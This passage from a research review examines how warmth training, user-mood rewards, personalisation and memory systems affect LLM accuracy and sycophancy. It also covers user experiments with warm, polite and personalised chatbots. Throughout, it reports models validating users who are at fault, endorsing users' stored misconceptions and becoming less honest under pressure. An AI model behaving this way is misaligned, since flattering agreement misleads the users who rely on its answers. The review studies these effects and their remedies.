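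The test format may matter even more. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the Oxford models wrote free-form answers. A model that has to pick an option has little chance to soften a correction into an error, and the Oxford models did about as well on multiple-choice questions after warmth training as before. TriviaQA was open-ended in both studies. On that test, Shi and colleagues found that warm wording left the Llama and Qwen models four points less accurate than the original wording did, close to the Oxford figure of 4.9, but left the DeepSeek model nine points more accurate.

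The obvious next experiment is to train the five Oxford models on the original responses with the Oxford settings, then test their free-text answers to questions with and without a false belief.

### Training for warmth without losing accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two remedies that they did not test. Developers could reward a model for warmth and accuracy together, or train it on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists.

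Shi and colleagues tried a related approach, using 4,803 examples from maths, medicine, safety, mental health and other subjects that resembled the test questions. Even when every response in the examples was warm, none of the three models lost more than three points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. But the models may have kept their scores more easily because they did not become much warmer. On a test of counselling responses, Llama's score rose from 3.47 to 3.61, compared with 4.28 after warm training on ShareGPT.

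The warm models also became less honest under pressure. Their scores fell by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs when a prompt pushes them to. Scores held up better when the tone suited the subject, with warmth only for emotional support. They fell by 8 and 6 points for two models and rose by 20 for the third. Neither approach eliminated sycophancy. Llama had the best result on a separate sycophancy test, where it avoided siding with the user in 10% of cases instead of 4%.

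In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked at where the sycophancy comes from. They trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good responses. The model talked to simulated users and got a higher reward when those users ended up in a better mood. In the standard set of user profiles for this kind of training, about a quarter of the users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied that share from zero to 50%.

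The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. Before training, the model told 34% of the posters whom the Reddit community had judged to be at fault that they were not. This figure rose by three to four points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users. With no such users, it stayed between 34% and 36%. Rewarding the model for users' feelings therefore made it sycophantic only when enough users wanted to be told they were right.

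Zhang and colleagues also calculated sensitivity and response bias, here for the model's judgements rather than a reader's. Training made the model more likely to clear everyone, including people who had asked for honesty, but no worse at telling who was at fault. Among people at fault, the share it cleared rose by 11 percentage points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points when they made no request.

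The study covers moral judgements and treats Reddit verdicts as the "right" answers, so its findings may not apply to factual errors. The models' scores on a test of emotional intelligence also hardly changed, so it is unclear how much more empathetic the training made them. Still, the study gives developers something specific to check, namely who the simulated users are and what they want.

A third approach changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for patterns of activity in Llama 2 that correspond to warmth and sycophancy, and tried to strengthen the first and weaken the second. The unaltered model scored 85% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth. Suppressing sycophancy alone cut it to 46%, but also cut warmth to 26.5%. Adding warmth back in the usual way raised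 it only to 30%. Mathematically separating the two patterns first raised it to 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5%. This was a real improvement, but the model was still much less warm than the unaltered one. Adding warmth alone did not increase sycophancy, although at 85% there was little room for it to rise.

### Whether the result applies to commercial assistants

The Oxford study is good evidence that one common way of making a model warmer can make it less accurate. It is weaker evidence about the assistants most people use now. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The researchers also started from finished models and trained them for warmth alone. A large laboratory can train for warmth, accuracy and resistance to false beliefs together, and keep adjusting the mixture until the errors go away.

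Ibrahim and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that every method of adding warmth has the same effect, and they note that commercial training may be more sophisticated. But they reply that many developers of companionship and counselling apps will use simple fine-tuning much like theirs. They also argue that their tests may understate the problem, because their training conversations were less intimate than those on such apps. However, they concede that messages combining sadness, a personal disclosure and a factual question may be rare in practice.

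Better training helps only if developers notice the problem, and standard tests can miss it. The Oxford models' scores for knowledge and maths barely changed while their free-text answers got worse. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with sycophancy. Their trained Qwen models stayed within about four points of the original on a standard sycophancy test but cleared 6 to 25 points more of the authors who were at fault. They also tested six publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. When at-fault authors had asked for honesty, five of the six cleared more of them than the models they were built from did.

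In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually accurate*, Ibrahim rejected the conclusion that "warmth is bad" and said that a warmer answer is not necessarily more accurate. Ibrahim also said the paper covers only "the model-side end of the question".

A user who accepts 70% of wrong answers would accept about 5.7 errors per 100 answers from the original GPT-4o and 8.6 from the warm version, based on their error rates on plain questions. This assumes the user is equally critical of both, and only experiments with people can show whether a warm tone changes how critical users are.

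## Warm and personally framed answers: three user experiments

Three experiments have tested how users respond when an assistant's wording varies but the substance of its answers stays the same. Their results look contradictory. People accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one, but fewer from a polite chatbot than from a neutral one. When an assistant argued against a panel of experts, warmth and personal framing each made it less persuasive on their own, but not when combined.

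### A warm chatbot and a web search

For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with answers from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral chatbot or a warm one that praised the question, used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use any other source.

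Chatbots tend to get these questions wrong by missing a detail. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which hunted people in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. The chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads disease but does not eat people.

The odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one (an increase of 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds.

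Acceptance of right answers rose by almost as much (0.66 in log-odds, p = .057). Yazan and colleagues stress that only the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant, but the two effects are similar in size and their p-values fall just either side of the .05 threshold. The data therefore give no good reason to think that warmth affects wrong answers more than right ones.

This looks like a change in response bias, people's general readiness to accept answers. If warmth had only reduced their sensitivity, they would have accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some change in sensitivity as well. The table compares the effect of warmth with the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each of the other factors in the same analysis.

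| Factor | Odds of accepting a right answer | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot | × 1.9 | × 2.1 |
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| More familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| Question seems harder for a chatbot | × 0.2 | × 0.2 |
| More visits to other AI sources | × 1.7 | × 0.9 |

Trust, familiarity and perceived difficulty also raised or lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers together. Visiting other AI sources was the only factor associated with accepting more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.

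Accepting answers more readily can help users if the assistant is usually right. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and users of its neutral version accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Effects of the size found here would raise those figures to about 89% and 67%. In every 100 answers, users would accept 7.7 more right ones and 1.7 more wrong ones. Warmth would then do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

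Warmth also had no detectable effect on how often people chose the right option when the chatbot was wrong. One possible reason is that each question had four options, so warmth may have moved some people from one wrong answer to another. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a fall in accuracy. The estimate was a 25% reduction in the odds of a right answer, but the interval runs from a 58% reduction to a 35% increase.

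The evidence that warmth increases acceptance is fairly weak. Warmth had a statistically significant effect in only one of the five main models of agreement and accuracy. The models also adjust for participants' confidence, their trust in chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants reported all three after seeing the chatbot's answers, so warmth may have influenced these ratings, and adjusting for them could then distort its estimated effect.

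Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth nudges people subconsciously when they find conflicting information. They point out that only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. Four counted the tone against the chatbot and three counted it in its favour. But people can notice a tone without mentioning it, and the researchers did not record what information participants found elsewhere.

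### Who checks the answers

A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened. Eighty-two people consulted at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and only the remaining 54 did so for some questions but not others. Checking therefore seems to have been mostly a personal habit.

People were about as likely to open another website when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They opened one more often if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief made them reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other websites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The researchers found no sign that warmth changed how much people checked, though these estimates were very imprecise.

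In their written comments, 115 participants said they checked answers under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. This is more selective than their browsing suggests. However, some may have counted asking the chatbot again or using another AI tool as checking, so the comments and the website visits are not directly comparable.

Opening more websites was not associated with higher accuracy. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose subjects on which sources conflict. For example, a landscape gardener who doubted the chatbot's claim that Venezuela came second to Brazil for plant diversity could have checked Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries, which made the same mistake of ranking Venezuela above Colombia. Participants often said they looked for agreement between sources, and they saw the chatbot's answer first, so a single page that repeated its mistake could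 have seemed like confirmation.

People who used more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate on average. But when the same person used more AI sources than usual on a question, their accuracy did not improve. People who habitually compare several AI tools may be better at this kind of task. The evidence therefore does not show that checking answers against more AI sources works, although the researchers recommend it.

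Checking was probably more common in this experiment than in everyday use. A "Web Search" button stood next to the chatbot, and participants knew the extension was recording which pages they opened. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

### A polite chatbot in a quiz

Pak and colleagues found that a polite chatbot made students less likely to accept wrong answers. They expected this because people had relied more on the less polite versions of automated decision aids in an earlier experiment. In the new experiment, 120 students at a university and a military academy took a hard 30-question quiz with help from a chatbot that gave 21 right answers and nine wrong ones. Another 76 students took the quiz without AI and scored 39%.

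The polite chatbot's answers contained phrases such as "With respect". In one example, a student asks who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The right answer is the architect Julia Morgan, and the wrong one credits an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni. The researchers had commercial chatbots write neutral versions of both answers and then add politeness. They assigned 68 of the students to the neutral chatbot and 52 to the polite one.

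Pak and colleagues give hit figures of 64% for the neutral group and 62% for the polite group, and false-alarm figures of 25% and 20% respectively. These cannot be the shares of right and wrong answers that students accepted. The polite group scored 69% on the quiz, but if it had accepted 62% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, its score could have been at most about 67%, even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer had then chosen the right option.

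The figures do fit if they are shares of all 30 questions, and a note in the paper describes them as proportions of trials. Dividing the hits by 70% and the false alarms by 30% then gives the acceptance rates in the table. Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are calculated from these averages.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Published hits, as a share of all questions | 64% | 62% |
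| Published false alarms, as a share of all questions | 25% | 20% |
| Right answers accepted (of 21) | 91% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 9) | 83% | 67% |
| d′ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| c | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The correction makes the students look much less critical. They accepted between two thirds and five sixths of the wrong answers, whereas the published figures suggest a quarter or fewer. The correction also makes the benefit of politeness look larger. On average, students accepted 7.5 of the nine wrong answers from the neutral chatbot and 6 from the polite one. They accepted similar numbers of right answers, 19.2 of 21 from the neutral chatbot and 18.6 from the polite one.

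Politeness therefore seems to have improved sensitivity by more than the "modest" amount that Pak and colleagues describe. Their measures of sensitivity and bias match the uncorrected figures, so they understate the improvement. They also make both groups look cautious, although students chose the neutral chatbot's answer on 89% of questions and the polite chatbot's on 82%.

Whether politeness also made students more cautious depends on which measure of bias is used. The polite group's c was closer to zero, which suggests more caution. But the researchers used B″, on which negative values mean a tendency to accept answers. Calculated from the corrected averages, B″ is about −0.28 for the neutral group and −0.37 for the polite group, which suggests slightly less caution.

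Students with the polite chatbot rated the quiz as more mentally demanding (4.7 compared with 3.8). Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording made the students pay more attention. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

The polite wording may have helped for reasons unrelated to politeness. It was unusual and often awkward, so students may have read it more slowly, and it added about eight to ten words per answer. In the Hearst Castle example, the polite version of the wrong answer also ended with the statement that the story "warrants polite further inquiry", a phrase with no equivalent in the polite version of the right answer. If other wrong answers contained similar hints of doubt, students could have used them to spot errors. Testing several independently written polite versions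 of each answer would help to separate these explanations.

Students also learned after every question whether their choice was right. Jones and colleagues found that people needed this kind of feedback to learn that an adviser was unreliable. Both groups in the quiz received it, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but politeness might help less when nobody points out the mistakes. Before choosing each answer, the students also rated the chatbot's expertise, the quality of its response and their trust in it, which ordinary users do not have to stop and do.

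### Warmth and personal context in a flood budget

*Personalized to Persuade* tested warmth together with contextualisation. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

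They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone. The warm version opened by praising the question and added emojis. The contextualised version introduced its explanation with "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the person's field or interest, and used analogies and terms from it. Afterwards, participants decided on the budget again and rated their confidence again.

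| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approving to rejecting the budget | Trust in the assistant's competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal context | 11.5 points | 60% (41 of 68) | 5.1 |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.4 points | 54% (39 of 72) | 4.8 |
| Warm, no personal context | 4.0 points | 58% (42 of 73) | 4.9 |
| Warm, contextualised | 8.2 points | 56% (44 of 78) | 4.8 |

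The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal context reduced this effect by about 7 points. Adding both reduced it by only about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither warmth nor context had a detectable effect on trust.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise or personal references may have made the assistant seem keen to persuade, or that the analogies may have diluted its arguments. Personal references may also have seemed out of place in a neutral answer but natural in a warm one. The researchers could not test these explanations because they did not ask participants whether the answers seemed manipulative, relevant or natural.

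Differences in length and readability also make it hard to isolate the effect of each cue. Contextualised answers averaged about 119 words, compared with 98 for the others. Warmth did not change the length, but both cues made the answers easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither cue on its own had a statistically significant effect. However, the adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because the cues themselves caused some of these differences.

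Answer length cannot easily explain why warmth and contextualisation together did better than either alone. Contextualisation added 21 words whether the assistant was warm or neutral, but it lowered persuasion only when the assistant was neutral. The combined effect also remained significant after adjustment for length.

That result still needs to be replicated. The 95% interval for the interaction between warmth and context runs from 2 to 21 points, and the estimate was smaller than the sample could reliably detect. Statistically significant estimates from samples this small tend to be larger than the true effect. The separate effects of warmth and context were also both measured against the same 102 people who used the plain assistant. If those people were unusually easy to persuade, warmth and context would both look harmful.

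Most people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whatever its style. Only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. The assistant therefore seems to have influenced people strongly, but some of that influence may have come from the arguments themselves. The experiment had no group that read the same arguments from a person or in a plain document, and no group that decided again without seeing any arguments.

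The study could also have missed a real difference in decisions. About 70 people in each style group had first approved the budget, so the difference between two styles has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A 7-point change in confidence may also be too small to alter a yes-or-no decision.

Participants also had no personal stake in the budget. Because there was no correct decision, the experiment cannot show whether warmth or context makes people worse at detecting errors.

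### What counts as warm

The warm chatbots in both experiments by Yazan and colleagues praised the user's question and used emojis. The polite chatbot in the quiz did neither. Pak and colleagues asked for polite answers that sounded less conversational and more like an encyclopedia, so "with respect" may have made the chatbot seem formal instead of friendly. This could explain why politeness and warmth had opposite effects on the acceptance of wrong answers. But the quiz also differed in other ways, including its feedback and unusual wording, so the contrast does not prove that formality makes people more careful.

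Unlike the models in the Oxford study, the chatbots in these three experiments mostly added friendly phrases to factual or policy answers, so the experiments tested little empathy. The results may not apply to someone who is upset and asks a companion app for medical advice.

Participants also saw the neutral chatbots as fairly warm. On a 7-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot's warmth 4.8 in *The Decision to Verify* and 4.5 in *Personalized to Persuade*, compared with 5.7 and 5.4 for the warm versions. A comparison with a colder assistant might have produced different results.

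Politeness can also mean giving advice indirectly. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine making choices such as ordering a burger, fries and a coke. A direct chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead, while a polite one made suggestions with phrases such as "have you considered". The polite chatbot provoked less reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be limiting their freedom. People were more willing to follow its advice but found it less engaging. The experiment did not test whether this kind of politeness would also make people more willing to follow bad advice.

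### Friendly wording and agreement

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tried to separate praising users from agreeing with them. They had 224 American adults discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot either adapted to the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. When adapting, it gave only the benefits to people who favoured self-driving cars and only the risks to those who were sceptical.

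Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, with higher scores meaning that it seemed less artificial and insincere.

| Tone | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Neutral | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Agreement made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Some people who received both praise and agreement called the chatbot a "yes man". One person whose neutral chatbot agreed with them thought this was because their arguments were good, although the researchers had instructed it to agree.

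Sun and Wang conclude that an assistant that agrees with people in a neutral tone could lead them to trust it too much. This is plausible, because obvious flattery gives users a reason to be suspicious and neutral agreement does not. But the evidence for an effect on trust is indirect. They found that tone and agreement together affected how authentic the chatbot seemed, and that authenticity was statistically linked to trust. Participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so trusting the chatbot may have led them to judge it more authentic.

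The experiment also did not fully separate praise from agreement. The complimentary chatbot's instructions included the phrase "You're absolutely right!", even when it was supposed to present both sides. Participants also perceived little difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 5.0 and the neutral one 4.8 on a scale of how friendly and complimentary each seemed.

Agreement may have helped reinforce people's opinions, but the evidence is weak. Among people who began with a positive or negative view and used the neutral chatbot, 73% kept or strengthened that view when the chatbot agreed with them, compared with 57% when it presented both sides. With roughly 50 people in each group, a difference of this size could be due to chance. The average change in opinion was also no larger with the chatbots that agreed with people.

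Sun and Wang's topic, self-driving cars, has no single right answer, so they could not measure whether people accepted more errors. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) tested agreement with false statements in a task with 100 people. Participants whose model agreed with their supposed false beliefs chose to trust it only 58% of the time, and said they trusted it less afterwards. The comparison group's trust rose. This suggests that agreement can reduce trust when people can tell that the model is agreeing with something false, which they cannot do with opinions about self-driving cars.

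The warm chatbots in the other experiments used friendly wording without siding with the user. The chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* called every question amazing but gave prepared answers. The assistant in the flood experiment had no information about whether the participant had approved the budget. These results are therefore evidence about tone, not about what happens when an assistant uses personal information to agree with someone.

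### Personalised persuasion

The flood experiment's results may seem surprising because people often assume that personal information makes an AI more persuasive, and some studies support this. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had information about its opponent. Matz and colleagues also found that messages matched to people's personality or values could work better than generic ones.

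Other experiments found little benefit from personalisation. Lin and colleagues ran three political persuasion experiments in which every chatbot personalised its arguments, and their later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. With no comparison group, these experiments could show that the conversations persuaded people, but not whether personalisation was the reason. A fourth experiment added a group that received arguments without personalisation and found no significant difference in persuasion.

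The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. Its experiments, with about 77,000 people, tested three methods of personalisation: giving a model personal information in its instructions, training it on conversations that used such information, and using the information to select its most persuasive responses. The information for the second and third methods included people's age, education, party and initial opinion, along with their reasons for holding it. Personalisation had a small effect compared with changes to the model, its training or its strategy for arguing.

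Personalisation can also backfire when it is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalised donation appeals with generic ones and with appeals written for a different kind of person. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of the two studies, while mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant that guesses wrong about a user might therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't guess.

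The type of personalisation probably matters too. In the flood experiment, the assistant used each person's background to explain the same arguments, but did not choose arguments to suit their values or opinions. Yazan and colleagues cite another experiment in which explanations based on users' own criteria for a decision increased agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. Matching someone's way of speaking may be less effective. In another experiment they cite, people relied less on models that imitated the variety of English spoken by their own social group.

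Personalisation looks better in surveys than in most of these experiments. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used AI for emotional support. Those who found the AI more personalised and humanlike also trusted it more. But people who already trust an assistant may be more inclined to see its answers as personal. They may also tell it more about themselves, which would actually make its answers more personal.

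Style can also affect trust without changing behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises experiments in which chatbots asked for charitable donations using different emotional language or personalities. These differences affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

A five-day experiment at Google DeepMind provides more direct evidence about wrong suggestions. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version used a summary of a questionnaire the person filled in beforehand, another used summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third used no personal information. People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them see the chatbot as more competent or feel closer to it. Ratings of competence and closeness rose over the five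 days in all three groups.

After the last conversation, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object. The AI offered ideas, some impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible ones. Those who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept detectably more of the impossible ideas. Those whose chatbot had remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas, but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

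On the first day, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive for a chatbot to know so much so soon. That could apply to the version that used the questionnaire, but the version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. It had only instructions to personalise its answers, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the difference.

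## Memory and agreement with the user's mistakes

Memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. It saves people from repeating themselves, but it can also preserve their mistakes. Several studies from 2026 found that many models agree with a user's mistakes more often when they have a profile of the user or notes from past chats. Almost all of this research examines the models' answers rather than whether people notice the errors in them.

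### How a stored mistake changes an answer

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so an assistant with memory needs extra software. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. In extraction, a language model reads a past conversation and writes short notes about the user, which the system stores. In retrieval, the system looks up notes when the user asks something new. In formatting, it adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before answering.

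Commercial assistants may use a simpler version. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These suggest that the assistants usually add the same notes at the start of every conversation, whatever the user asks.

In one of Bensal and colleagues' examples, a simulated user mistakenly said that vegetarians and meat-eaters smoke about equally, so studies comparing their health need not account for smoking. The assistant replied that smoking often differs between the groups and that researchers should account for it, but the user did not change position. Mem0, a commercial memory system, then recorded that the user "believes smoking habits are generally similar across dietary groups" and left out the assistant's correction.

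Later, a model was asked a medical exam question about which lifestyle factors do not distort comparisons between vegetarians and meat-eaters. It correctly chose D without memory, but when Mem0's note was listed above the question, it chose A, the wrong option that fitted the user's belief. The question did not mention that belief, so a user reading the answer would have had no sign of where the error came from.

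The model kept the right answer when the researchers replaced the note with a short summary that included the assistant's correction. But with another memory system, the model still switched to A, even though the system had stored the user's claim, the opposite claim and the assistant's advice to allow for differences in smoking.

### Memory systems and plain chat history

The example comes from MIST, a benchmark that Bensal and colleagues built at the AI company Writer. It uses 398 science and medicine questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question, a language model invented a plausible misconception. Two models then acted out a conversation in which a user defended it and an assistant politely disagreed. Five models answered the questions with no context, with the full conversation, or with notes from one of three memory systems: Mem0, MemOS and Zep.

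The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly without context adopted the user's mistake. The ranges cover the three memory systems.

| Model | Science, full conversation | Science, memory systems | Moral, full conversation | Moral, memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 2.8–4.3% | 6.1% | 17.1–41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 3.7–6.8% | 1.6% | 15.9–40.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.5% | 10.3–14.4% | 6.4% | 21.0–55.3% |
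| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 6.5–8.8% | 16.2% | 31.8–69.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 5.7% | 4.9–7.2% | 9.1% | 17.3–46.7% |

On science questions, the harm was fairly small. Memory made GPT-5.2 adopt one to three more mistakes per 100 questions it could answer, and made no clear difference to MiniMax 2.5. Memory also had no noticeable effect on a set of maths questions that GPT-5.2 nearly always got right. The researchers suggest that models are most easily swayed when a question is ambiguous and the model is less confident.

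The effects in the moral dilemmas are much larger but harder to interpret. In one dilemma, a bully demands everyone's lunch money, and the "right" answer is to stand up to the bully instead of running away. If a user has said that it is safer to avoid confrontation, an assistant that recommends leaving may be respecting a reasonable preference. The question is also worded in terms of what "the user" should do, which could make a model more likely to use its notes about the user. Bensal and colleagues chose dilemmas with strong public agreement about the right action, but recommending a different action isn't the same as getting a fact wrong.

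They conclude that extraction causes most of the problem, based on tests in which they replaced the notes with the full conversation and varied the wording of the surrounding prompt. On moral questions, models adopted the user's mistake 31% of the time with notes in the usual memory prompt and 13% of the time with the conversation in a minimal prompt. Extraction accounts for 10 to 15 points of the 19-percentage-point difference, depending on which change is made first, and the memory prompt accounts for the rest. A list headed "Available memories" may therefore make a model take a user's opinions more seriously.

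The notes probably cause sycophancy more by leaving out particular information than by shortening the conversation. Summaries produced about half as much sycophancy as notes, and their length made no consistent difference. GPT-5.2 with Mem0 adopted the user's moral view 44% of the time when the assistant had supported the user, and 42% when it had openly disagreed. The rate fell to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake. Mem0 evidently recorded changes in the user's opinion but not the assistant's objections.

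Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies for Mem0: adding a warning that memories might contain misconceptions, passing the assistant's messages to the extraction step along with the user's, and replacing the notes with a summary. They also tested how well each version answered questions about long earlier conversations.

| Version | Science, mistakes adopted | Moral, mistakes adopted | Recall of past conversations |
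|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and did not harm recall, although GPT-5.2 still adopted twice as many moral mistakes as it did with the full conversation. The two more successful remedies are not ready for use. The researchers included the assistant's messages by labelling them as the user's, and some notes then described the user as holding conflicting views. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as conversations accumulated.

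### Profiles and mistakes in the current message

In MIST, the user's mistake appeared only in the earlier conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes this problem from the more familiar kind of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with what the user has just said. Memory can make that kind worse too.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with 14 models and 3,298 messages. Each message came from an invented user and contained a claim that a model might wrongly endorse. The researchers used the same messages in 13 conditions, varying whether the model was first given a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), both or neither. They used another model to judge whether each answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Its judgements matched those of human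 raters about 92% of the time.

| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +7.0 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long technical conversation | −1.5 |
| Long conversation with personal details but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Profile of the same user, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
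| Profile of the same user, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |

A different user's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on whether the profile fitted the person asking. The effect was also smaller when a technical conversation came between the profile and the question. That conversation alone lowered agreement by 1.5 points, but with the profile before it, agreement was 2.4 points above the baseline. The profile therefore added about 3.9 points, compared with 7.0 without the conversation. Assistants that place a profile at the start of a conversation may be most affected by it in the first few messages.

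Models varied widely around the seven-point average. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. How users presented their claims had a larger effect than the profile. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the messages to provoke agreement and used synthetic users, so the results measure how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often real assistants agree with users' mistakes. They also describe the study as a test of explicit profiles, whereas real memories may be sparse or full of irrelevant details.

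### Memory built from real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation or a memory profile extracted from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts.

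The conflicts came from Reddit posts, and other Reddit users had judged each poster to be at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the poster had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Whole conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
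| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. This fits the MIST results, but extraction may not be the only reason. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than anything in the profile.

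GPT 5.1's results show that personal context does not always make a model more sycophantic. Llama 4 Scout's results are harder to interpret because some long conversations made it produce nonsense, and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations. They also suggest that its profiles may have had no effect because it wrote them badly.

Some of the increase occurred even without information about the user. Long conversations between other chatbots, with no personal details, raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. But in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The two studies used different models, conversations and questions, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

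The students themselves rated another set of answers, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes. On average, adding the student's conversation did not move the explanations closer to the student's politics, but it did when the model could correctly guess the student's views.

The ten scenarios cover a narrow range and test advice about personal conflicts rather than factual accuracy. The researchers also could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, because companies do not make these available through the interface that researchers use, so they built the profiles with a simpler method.

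### Memories that intrude on other questions

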